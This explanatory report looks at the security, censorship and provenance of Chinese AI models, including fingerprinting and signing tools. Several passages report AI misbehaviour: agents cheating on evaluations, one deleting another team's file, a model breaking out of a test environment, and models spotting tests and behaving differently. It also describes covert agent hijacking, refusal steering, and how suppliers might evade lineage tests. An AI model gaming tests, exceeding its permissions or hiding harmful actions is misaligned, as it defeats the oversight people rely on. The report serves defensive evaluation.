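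The two comparison models came from different Western companies and had 70 billion and 120 billion parameters. R1 is much larger than both and older than the 120-billion-parameter model. These differences affect the baseline scores, but they don't explain why R1's code got worse when only the customer changed.

No direct replication of CrowdStrike's finding seems to have appeared. Arghire (2026) reports more hackable code for an American defence contractor, but with a different prompt. The closest academic test is *SecDrift* (2026), which varied the industry the code was for rather than the prompt's political content. The share of vulnerable code differed consistently between models, from 11.6% to 16.1% among those that answered fully, but not between industries. R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts, so its lower share of vulnerable code is hard to interpret. *SecDrift* therefore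 doesn't confirm or refute CrowdStrike's finding, but it suggests that just naming a customer in the prompt doesn't generally make code less secure.

### Political slant and the language of the question

China's content rules are the most likely source of political slant, and the training that produces it is probably intentional. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to i-HLS. It was designed to find the Chinese government's slant, so it can't show whether the American models are slanted on other subjects.

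The slant can vary greatly by language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese it was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions since its DeepSeek evaluation, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

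If some of the Munich company's customers write in Chinese, testing only in English could miss most of the problem. German was not among the four languages, so the company would have to test in German itself.

The pattern fits the content rules, since services in mainland China mostly answer in Chinese. But developers could also produce it unintentionally, because Chinese websites are censored and a model trained on them may learn the official account of events along with the language.

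But training text doesn't explain refusals well, especially when the model knows the answer. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen3 models that usually gave false answers about subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs but occasionally gave correct ones. When the researchers showed a model its own false answers as if another model had written them, it spotted the falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored American model did. The models must have learned the facts and then learned not to state them.

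Researchers have published methods for producing such behaviour. *Adversarial Alignment* (2026) describes using one model to write attacks on China as test material and instructing a model to answer from "the Chinese position". The paper shows that holding a model to official positions can be an explicit training goal, but it isn't evidence that any particular developer used this method.

Slant can also pass to a derivative model, though some traits may be lost. *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censored and found that models distilled from R1 inherited the censorship only imperfectly. Casademunt and colleagues excluded the distilled version built on Meta's Llama from their study because it gave far fewer false answers than R1. In CrowdStrike's coding tests, however, the Llama version often reacted to political terms even more strongly than R1.

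*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, separates "hard" censorship, where the model refuses to answer, from "soft" censorship, where it evades the question. Soft censorship is harder to notice, particularly for a user who doesn't know the subject, because a refusal at least shows that something is missing. Counting refusals, the easiest way to test for slant, would miss soft censorship completely.

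### Attempts to remove the censorship

Further training can remove much of the censorship, sometimes by accident. Casademunt and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to be honest, using examples unrelated to China. They then asked it 90 questions, ten times each. The share of known facts that appeared in its answers rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

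The 90 questions came from those with the least accurate answers in a set of 960, so the starting figure is lower than an ordinary user would see. Even training on a standard set of everyday chats made the model's answers more truthful, but training on the same chats with answers written by a DeepSeek model made them less truthful. The Munich company may therefore weaken the censorship unintentionally if it trains Qwen on its own complaints, or strengthen it if a Chinese model wrote the examples.

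Casademunt and colleagues also tested a method that needs no training, in which they put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before each sensitive question. This made answers much more accurate in R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and the largest Qwen3.5 model, which had all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. No method eliminated every falsehood. Casademunt and colleagues also cite work by Rager and others showing that models advertised as "decensored" can still refuse in line with the party's positions.

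Another approach, called steering, leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's activations while it runs. Researchers find a direction in the activations associated with refusing, then push the model away from it. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), steering cut refusals on politically sensitive Chinese questions from 92% to 24% in a Qwen model with 80 billion weights. In two versions with 4 billion weights each, refusals fell from more than 80% to about a third.

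Steering can also fail. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) tried 30 settings on a small Qwen model that had not yet been trained for chat, and none produced a correct answer to any of five test questions. The test was tiny, but the result fits the idea that steering works best on refusals, which chat training adds. Whoever runs the model can also use the method in *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) to add censorship as well as reduce it.

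A company that removes a model's censorship has to retest the model on more than politics, because a method that weakens all refusals may also make the model more willing to help with harmful requests. *Refusal Steering* tries to avoid this by targeting political refusals and checking that the others remain.

### How well nationality predicts behaviour

Comparisons across many developers show that models from the same country differ widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in agent hijacking run by the American firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the reply to the user.

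Every model sometimes failed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least robust, with 8.5%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was in between at 4.8%. Kimi K2 can't read images, so it skipped the tasks that involved operating a computer screen, where Gemini did especially badly. Gemini would still have come last without those tasks, though by a smaller margin.

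The organisers later ran a fixed set of successful attacks against all 13 models and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Country | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Alibaba | China | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Amazon | United States | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | United States | 45% |
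| Kimi K2, without reasoning | Moonshot | China | 35% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | Moonshot | China | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | United States | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | United States | 2.5% |

The percentages are high because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. The set also included more attacks taken from successes against vulnerable models, which makes those models look somewhat worse than they are. Even so, Nova was a less secure agent than Kimi K2, so choosing it because it was American would not have improved security.

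Nationality was still a somewhat useful guide, because the most robust models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, were all American. But three of the four open-weight models were Chinese, so it is hard to separate the effect of a model's origin from that of its openness in the competition's results. The fourth, a Llama-based model that Meta had designed to resist hijacking, also did not match the best closed models.

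Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and how its developer trained it matter more than how capable the model is. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro shows how much one developer can improve between versions. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper, which is a possible source of bias, but the participants didn't know which model they were attacking. The participants could also see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

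These results describe models from 2025. Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan's newer tests of cheating also show large differences among American models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one run, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a rate of 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon.

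The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a British government environment for testing hacking skills. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in similar breaches.

Models from both countries can also recognise some tests, which makes good results harder to trust. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer in CAISI's tests than it would be in a real office. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. During one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

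The Munich company can reduce this problem by testing the exact version it plans to run, with its own tools and realistic complaints. Dziemian and colleagues have published their testing software, along with 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

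## How to tell which model a product is built on

The company in Munich can test the exact version it plans to run only if it knows which model that is. Suppose it buys a ready-made complaints assistant from a supplier that calls the model its own. The supplier may have trained the model from scratch, or it may have downloaded Qwen, trained it further on customer emails and renamed it. Qwen3's Apache licence allows this, but the company would still want to know, because a backdoor or political slant in Qwen could have survived the supplier's training.

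Asking the assistant what it is doesn't prove which model it is built on. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), a paper on identifying models from their answers, shows that the prompt template for Qwen2.5's chat models automatically adds a line saying that the model is Qwen and was created by Alibaba Cloud. A supplier can replace that line with one giving any other name. A lineage test, which is a statistical test of whether one model was derived from another, provides better evidence.

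### The null hypothesis

Developers start training a model from random weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if each started from its own random draw. The test's null hypothesis, or starting assumption, is that the models are independent. The test measures how similar they are and calculates a p-value, the chance of a similarity at least that strong if they were independent. A very small p-value is evidence that the models share an ancestor.

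A failed test of independence doesn't show which model came first, but release dates usually do. Two companies that separately fine-tune Qwen will also produce models that fail the test, although neither copied the other.

A distilled model counts as independent under this definition because it started from its own random weights, even though it learned from another model's outputs. These tests therefore can't show whether a Chinese developer distilled an American model, which is a separate dispute.

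### Tests that compare weights

Zhu and colleagues' first test relies on the arbitrary numbering of units inside a network. A model has thousands of hidden units, each of which takes in some numbers and passes one on. If someone swaps unit 5 with unit 900 and moves their connections too, the model gives exactly the same answers. So if model A and model B are independent, unit 5 in A should be no more like unit 5 in B than like any other unit in B.

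To use this, a tester shuffles A's units at random 99 times and compares each shuffled copy with B. Under the null hypothesis, the original A is equally likely to take any place when all 100 versions are ranked by similarity to B. If it ranks first, the p-value is 1/100. A faster version pairs each unit in A with the most similar unit in B and checks whether their numbers match, which gives much smaller p-values without millions of shuffles.

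Zhu and colleagues ran this test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from France's Mistral, descended from Llama 2.

A supplier could defeat this version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that matches up the two models' units before comparing them. It can compare models with different designs, and it identified which layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model Meta had kept when making two smaller ones. Its output behaved like a p-value on 141 pairs of unrelated models, but it is not an exact one.

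*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compares two models' embedding tables, which have one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The test takes the tokens that both models share and finds the rotation that best turns one table into the other. This rotation should be random for unrelated models, but for related models it is close to a reordering of the columns, and often to no change at all.

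If n is the number of columns and c measures how close the rotation is to a renumbering (its maximum is n), the p-value satisfies approximately:

ln p ≤ ln(n!) − c²/2

The n! is there because the test picks the best of all n! possible renumberings, and some of them will look good by luck.

Zhang and Goldstein tested a hard case. They gave a small Qwen model with 896 columns a new tokenizer and reset its whole embedding table to zero. For n = 896, ln(n!) is about 5,199. After 1.64 billion tokens of retraining, c was 94.5, so c²/2 was about 4,465, less than ln(n!), and the test found nothing. After 12 billion tokens, c had risen to 325.9 and c²/2 to about 53,105, which gives a p-value of about 10^−20,806. The rest of the network had caused the new table to return to its old arrangement.

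A number that small rules out coincidence, but not every innocent explanation. For example, two models that start from the same random seed also count as related.

Adding random noise to hide a model's origin doesn't work well either. Noise as large as the embeddings left another small Qwen model doing little better than guessing on a standard knowledge test, but the lineage measure stayed at 99.8% of its maximum. Some deliberate disguises might still evade detection, and Zhang and Goldstein leave those for later work.

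On a public benchmark, their test found every related pair at a false-positive rate of 1%. Two older methods, HuRef and REEF, found 94.3% and 63.4%. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) helps explain why such tests work. In Qwen-style models, a fingerprint set by the random starting weights was detectable at every stage of training, and two models trained on the same data in the same order still had different fingerprints.

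### Solar Open and GLM

Some comparisons of weights are poor tests. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, accused another Korean company, Upstage, of building its Solar Open 100B model on Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was competing in a government project that required teams to train their models from scratch. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was that some of the two models' LayerNorm weights were 96.8% similar.

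LayerNorm weights are scaling factors. Each one multiplies a signal inside the model, and they typically start at 1 and remain positive. Ko compared them by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers (vectors) point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Two unrelated vectors can point in nearly the same direction only because all their numbers are close to 1. If each vector has 4,096 numbers with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of aᵢbᵢ is about 1 × 1 = 1, and the averages of aᵢ² and bᵢ² are both about 1² + 0.1² = 1.01. The cosine similarity is therefore about 1/1.01, or 0.99.

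Correlation avoids this by first subtracting each vector's mean. If the vectors are unrelated, the remaining ups and downs mostly cancel out. With 4,096 numbers per vector, chance alone typically produces a correlation within about 0.016 of zero (1/√4,096).

Ko's own company later redid the analysis this way. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives these results:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
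|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Microsoft's Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Microsoft's Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |

INTELLECT-3 is a known derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, while Phi is an unrelated model. Phi's cosine similarity figures come from its best-matching layers, whereas the 0.95 for Solar Open is an average, so these figures don't show that Phi is closer to GLM than Solar Open is. Solar Open also reached 0.99 in its best layer, and its results look more like Phi's than INTELLECT-3's.

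If Solar Open came from GLM, its tenth layer should resemble GLM's tenth layer more than GLM's thirtieth. Matching layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.950, compared with 0.940 for non-matching layers, and an average correlation of 0.013, compared with 0.011. These small differences give little evidence that Solar Open came from GLM.

The two sides also gave different figures for the share of the model at issue. Upstage put the LayerNorm weights at about 0.0004% of the total, The Asia Business Daily reported, while Sionic AI says less than 0.0002%. Both figures are right because each layer has two sets of 4,096 LayerNorm weights. One set across 47 layers comes to 192,512 weights, just under 0.0002% of 100 billion, and both sets come to just under 0.0004%.

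A correlation near zero doesn't prove that Solar Open is independent. INTELLECT-3's developer changed the later layers very little, so its near-perfect match doesn't show what a heavily retrained copy would look like. Sionic AI accepts that LayerNorm weights alone aren't enough to settle the question.

Upstage had stronger evidence in the model's training record, which it disclosed on 2 January at a public session broadcast live on YouTube. Ko apologised the next day for going public before checking further, and the science minister praised both sides. Upstage had also been accused of copying code. Digital Today reported that the company said it had reused open-source code from Hugging Face to make the model easier to run, and had since corrected the licence notice. Many unrelated models share code like this, so the reuse is not evidence of shared weights.

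### Pangu and Qwen

The case against Huawei is harder to dismiss. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), writing as the Honest AGI Community, claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They believe Huawei used upcycling, which means building a larger model from a smaller one's weights and then training it further. Huawei's technical report describes training the model on 13 trillion tokens.

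They examined the attention matrices, the four tables of weights in each layer that control how the model relates one word to another. For each table, they plotted the standard deviation of the weights across layers and compared the curves between models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 0.867 to 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The Pangu and Qwen curves for another part of the network also matched.

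Yoon and colleagues used correlation, so they didn't make the mistake made in the Solar Open case. On the benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used, their method found 99.2% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. A mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba itself had upcycled from a smaller Qwen also kept a curve similar to its parent's, as one would expect if the accusation were true.

Each curve has only a few dozen points, one per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so two curves can match closely by chance far more often than two lists of thousands of unrelated numbers. Unrelated models scored well above zero, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. A score of 0.927 is therefore unusual, but much less conclusive than a test with an exact p-value. Pangu also has a different tokenizer from Qwen, and Yoon and colleagues can only guess why.

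Huawei denied in July 2025 that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model. Zhang and Goldstein still described Pangu as a model "of unclear origin" in the February 2026 version of their paper. The evidence favours the accusers but doesn't prove their claim. The answer would affect which earlier model a user should compare Pangu with when looking for tampering, but not Pangu's nationality, since both companies are Chinese.

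### The order of the training data

A supplier that sells access to an assistant rarely shares its weights, so an outsider has to work from the assistant's answers. Comparing answers directly is risky. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real derivative.

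Testing a model for rare knowledge can reveal more about its origin. In a 2024 case that Zhang and Goldstein describe, testers checked whether a model called Llama3-V came from MiniCPM, a Chinese model, by asking it to read ancient Chinese characters carved on oracle bones. Few models are likely to have learned these characters, so the answers were useful evidence. But testers can only design such a test if they know what unusual material a developer used.

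Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test checks for a trace of the order in which a model was trained on its examples. Developers normally shuffle their training data, and later examples leave a slightly stronger trace in the model than earlier ones.

Suppose Alibaba suspects that the Munich company's supplier has used Qwen. It could proceed as follows:

1. Take a large random sample of Qwen's training texts and note where each came in the shuffled order.
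2. Find out how probable the supplier's model considers each text.
3. Calculate the correlation between those probabilities and the positions.

If the supplier's model is independent of Qwen, the positions are random numbers from Alibaba's shuffle, and the correlation should be close to zero. This holds even if the supplier trained on the same texts, because it would have shuffled them differently. The test is therefore much less likely to lead to a false accusation than a comparison of answers.

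The trace is faint. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically measured correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large enough sample makes even these convincing. With a million texts, chance produces correlations of about 0.001 (1/√1,000,000). A correlation of 0.01 is ten times that, which gives a p-value of around 10⁻²³. A correlation of 0.001 couldn't be distinguished from chance without many more texts.

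Researchers tested more than 40 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open research models. The derivatives had been made by fine-tuning, training on people's preferences, or averaging several fine-tuned versions. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so their makers had escaped detection by damaging the models. The trace of OLMo's first pass through its training data was still detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, but detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries.

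Only someone who knows the order of the training data can run the test. Using the right texts in the wrong order would give a correlation near zero, whichever model the product was built on. Pythia's and OLMo's developers publish their training data and its order. Alibaba publishes neither for Qwen, so it could test the supplier's product but the Munich company could not.

Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could let others check the result by disclosing part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A sceptic should also ask for proof that the order existed before the dispute, because otherwise the developer could look at the product's answers and invent an order to match.

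The test can also catch errors in a model's documentation. One widely used Pythia model was supposedly trained on a dataset with duplicates removed. The test rejected that account with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, and the model was almost certainly trained on the version with duplicates.

The test is much weaker when the tester has only the product's published text. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another can work with a few hundred, but the tester has to repeat the last part of the original training several times.

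### Questions that single out one model

Buyers can run other tests themselves if the suspected base is open-weight. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) construct about 300 odd-looking prompts for a given base model. Each prompt makes that model slightly more likely to begin its response with one particular word than with another. If the product shows the same tendency on far more of the prompts than unrelated models do, it probably has the same base.

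The method was tested on five base models and about 700 derivatives. From the products' text alone, it detected 87–96% of the further-trained models and 81–98% of the compressed ones, and it wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models. For Qwen3-8B, the detection rates were 94% and 81%. Most of the derivatives it missed had lost a lot of ability. A supplier that knew the exact prompts could train its model to evade detection, but one that knew only the general method almost always failed. Building the prompts for an 8-billion-weight model takes about 60 hours on one graphics processor.

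Stemma, from July 2026, uses multiple-choice questions instead. Its name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars work out which copy came from which by looking for inherited variations. Stemma looks for questions that the base model consistently gets wrong by choosing an answer that an unrelated model rarely picks. Correct answers don't help, since every good model gives them. It asks the product each of the best 40 questions four times, with the options in a different order each time, for 160 questions in total.

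In one example, the chat version of a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model gave the same answer as its base on 39 of 40 selected questions. A small Qwen3 model, counted as unrelated in this test, matched the base on only 10. With random questions, the gap was much narrower, with 32 matches for the chat version and 21 for the Qwen3 model.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, it caught 86 of the 98 related ones, or 87.8%. In a separate test with different system prompts, sampling settings and document search, it caught 93.5%. The related pairs included fine-tuned, compressed, merged and distilled versions, but only 14 involved a merged model, so the 12 misses could include most of the merged pairs.

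Results for the distilled models also need careful reading. One was a Mistral model trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, and the benchmark counts it as a relative of Mistral. If the Munich company's assistant were built on such a model, a correct result would trace it to a French model but would not show that it had been trained on a Chinese model's outputs.

Zhang and colleagues also retested Hu and colleagues' method and got very different results, with the method catching only 7.1% of related models at a false-positive rate of 1%. The main reason seems to be the prompt format. Base models are fingerprinted using plain-text prompts, but most finished products wrap every question in a chat template, which changes the answers. When the team used plain text on both sides, the best rival method caught 81.6%, compared with 89.8% for Stemma. Each team found its own method best, so a buyer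 should first try any test on a few products whose base model is known.

A positive result is also less conclusive than a 1% error rate suggests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 assistants are built on Qwen. Stemma would flag about 88 of them, plus about 9 of the other 900, so around 91% of the flagged products would be built on Qwen. If only 10 of the 1,000 were built on Qwen, it would flag about 9 of those and 10 others, so more than half of the flagged products would not be built on Qwen. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a Stemma score as the only basis for an accusation. They also assume that the supplier isn't trying to cheat. Their questions come from a public exam set, so a supplier could train its model to answer them differently.

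### Choosing among many candidates

The Munich company may have no particular base model in mind. If it runs a test with a 1% false-positive rate against 50 candidates, the chance of at least one false match is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test all the candidate models together. They measure how much each candidate's answers differ from the product's, then check whether the closest match is closer than chance would explain. If it is, they add that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest until no candidate passes. At the usual setting, the method is designed to list every true ancestor at least 95% of the time.

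The method was tested on 455 models with up to 3 billion weights. When 50 candidates included two real ancestors, its list contained both in 96% of cases. The list had an average of 2.1 names, so it rarely included any other models. By default, the method uses 100,000 prompts, all simple unfinished sentences.

The null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally close to the product, not that the product was trained independently. If the real base isn't among the candidates, a closely related model may stand out and end up on the list. Qiu and colleagues also propose using a high p-value as a "non-infringement score". That goes too far, because a high p-value shows only that the test found nothing, which could happen because the supplier's real base was missing from the candidates.

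| Test | What the tester needs | Related models found | Changes the models had gone through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | All 69 pairs | Long fine-tuning; pruning in the second test |
| Zhang and Goldstein | Both models' weights | All, at 1% false positives | Fine-tuning, pruning, upcycling, a new tokenizer |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Queries and the training order | All but six of 40+ with p ≤ 10⁻⁸ | Fine-tuning, averaging of fine-tuned versions |
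| Hu and colleagues | Queries and the base model's weights | 81–98%, with up to 1.5% false positives; 7.1% in a retest | Further training, compression |
| Stemma | Queries and the base model's weights | 87.8%, at 1% false positives | Fine-tuning, compression, merging, distillation (finds the base, not the teacher) |
| Qiu and colleagues | Queries to the product and all candidates | Every ancestor in 96% of cases, with two among 50 | Up to three steps of derivation |

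### Cursor's coding model

A product's traffic can reveal its base model without statistical analysis. In March 2026, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor released a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. Within days, a user noticed an internal model name in the tool's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's maker then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 by training Kimi further.

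Checking for a name like that takes little time or effort, and the company's confirmation made the evidence conclusive. But a supplier can change an internal name in seconds, so a product may still be built on a Chinese model even if no such model's name appears in its traffic.

### What a buyer, a developer and a regulator can establish

If the Munich company can only send questions to the assistant, it can get a reasonable indication of the base model but not proof. Stemma needs about five minutes on a graphics processor and a copy of the suspected base, which is easy to get for Qwen. A match justifies asking the supplier to explain. A failure to match is weaker evidence, because the test misses about one in eight derived models and covers only the bases the company tries.

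The company can check a model's origin much better if the supplier delivers the model to run on the company's own servers, because the company then has the weights. An ordinary computer can run Zhang and Goldstein's test on them, since it compares only one pair of tables at a time. A buyer that cares about origin could use the contract to require the supplier to name the base model and agree to a weight comparison.

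When a product hides its weights, a developer such as Alibaba can establish more than anyone else about whether the product is built on its model, because it knows the order in which the model saw its training data. Proof that a product is built on Qwen3 does not prove wrongdoing, because Qwen3's licence allows derivatives. A positive test for Kimi K2 could show that a very large product had left out the credit that Kimi K2's licence requires. A developer falsely accused of building on another model can respond as Upstage did, by showing how its own model developed from random weights.

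A regulator with the power to demand documents can confidentially compare a supplier's weights with those of public Chinese models and publish only the result. If the base model's weights aren't public, the regulator would also need the original developer's cooperation, which a Chinese company might refuse. These tests wouldn't reliably show that a supplier had trained its own model on a Chinese model's answers, so the regulator would have to examine the supplier's training records to establish that.

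## What signatures and training records prove

Lineage tests are a way to work out a model's ancestry from the model itself. A supplier can also provide records, such as a signature on the files, a list of what went into them or an account of the training. A buyer can check some of these records in minutes but has to trust the supplier for others, even when they carry a valid signature.

### Hashes and signatures

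The Munich company can already compare the hashes of its Qwen files with those of the official release. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. An attacker would have to try about 2^256 altered files to find one with the official hash. Even a dishonest developer trying to create two different files with the same hash before release would need about 2^128 attempts, still far more than any computer could make.

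The weak point is the web page that lists the hash, because someone who takes over the page can replace the hash along with the model. A digital signature avoids this by using two linked keys. Alibaba would keep one private and publish the other, and the check would go like this:

1. Alibaba hashes every file in the folder and lists the results.
2. It uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash of that list.
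3. The company hashes its own copies and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

In RSA, a common signature scheme, the signature on a hash h is s = h^d mod n, ignoring padding. The numbers n and e are public, and d is private. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that s^e mod n equals h. Nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to work out d from n and e when n is large enough.

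A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes. A company checking Qwen's signature still has to know that the key is Alibaba's and trust that nobody has stolen it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes verification as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended, which is true of its bytes but not necessarily of its behaviour. If Alibaba had planted a backdoor in Qwen, or had unknowingly trained it on web pages that someone else had poisoned, the signature would still be valid.

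### Signing tools and who uses them

The main tool for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version, and people from Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer led the project. The tool works on models of any format or size. According to OpenSSF, developers can sign with their own keys, with certificates or through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an online account and records it in a public log.

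With Sigstore, the developer doesn't have to guard a signing key for years, but the user has to know which account should have signed the model. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to enter the signer's claimed identity. If the user copies that identity from a fake download page, the fake model will pass the check.

Google (2023) argued that signatures would expose attacks like PoisonGPT. In that demonstration, researchers altered an open model to give false facts and uploaded it under a name very close to the original developer's. With signatures, the altered model would either fail the check or be traceable to the attacker. This works only if the user checks the signature, and even then it may identify only an account that the attacker created for the attack.

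Nvidia has signed the models in its own catalogue since 2025. Google (2025) was still planning to build signing into the sites where developers upload models, and the page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the tool "alpha", an early version. A company will probably find hashes but no signature for most downloads.

### From Alibaba's release to a finished product

Suppose Alibaba signed Qwen3-8B, whose weights take up about 16 gigabytes. A volunteer compresses them to about 5 gigabytes so that the model fits on a laptop. Compression changes the weights, so Alibaba's signature no longer matches. The volunteer can sign the new file and state which release it came from, but that signature proves only who made the statement. To check the statement, a buyer can run the same compression program with the same settings on the official weights and compare the hashes of the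 two files. The files should be identical.

A start-up then fine-tunes the compressed model on its customers' emails, and the chain breaks a second time. This break is harder to repair because the start-up can't hand out the emails. Even if a checker had them, repeating the training would probably give slightly different weights. Processors add numbers in varying orders, and rounding makes the order matter. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 comes to 1. These differences build up over a long training run, and the hashes won't match.

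Finally, the Munich company's supplier puts the model behind a web service. The company now receives no weights, so it has nothing to hash. Cursor's users were in this position with Composer 2.

Google's 2023 proposal suggested adding SLSA, a standard for recording how software was made, because a signature alone can't settle every question about a model. The volunteer's record would list the hashes of Alibaba's file and the compressed version, the start-up's record would continue from there, and a buyer could follow the hashes back to Alibaba. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, works towards records of this kind that nobody can alter unnoticed. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts a system for labelling photographs and videos to cover models, training data and fine-tuning as well. Even a complete chain of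 such records could contain false statements, though it would show who was responsible for them.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a model contains and where it came from. Two software-industry formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have had sections for AI models since 2023 and 2024. An outsider can check some of the entries much better than others:

| Entry | How an outsider can check it |
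|---|---|
| File hashes | Recalculate them |
| Design and number of weights | Read them from the files |
| Test scores | Repeat the tests |
| Base model | Run a lineage test |
| Training data | Supplier's word, unless the data are public |
| Later changes and who made them | Supplier's word, or a signed record from each party |
| Place of training and energy used | Supplier's word |

Some tools fill in a model's bill of materials automatically from its Hugging Face page. The bill then repeats the developer's own description, though it looks like an independent record. Signing it protects it against edits by other people but doesn't make the entry on training data more accurate. A blank entry can be more helpful than a filled one, because the buyer then knows what to ask.

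### Proving how a model was trained

To prove how it trained Qwen, Alibaba would have to disclose the training data and their order, the code, the random starting weights and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Someone else could then repeat the run. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, which is a fair guide to the price of a full check. American security agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data, but a person repeating the run would already have the data.

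*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, proposed that a verifier repeat only some of the stretches of training between checkpoints and see whether the results come close to the saved weights. This takes less computation than repeating the whole training run. The verifier has to allow a margin because rounding differences can prevent an exact match. Other researchers soon used that margin to forge records that passed the check and took less computation to make than real training.

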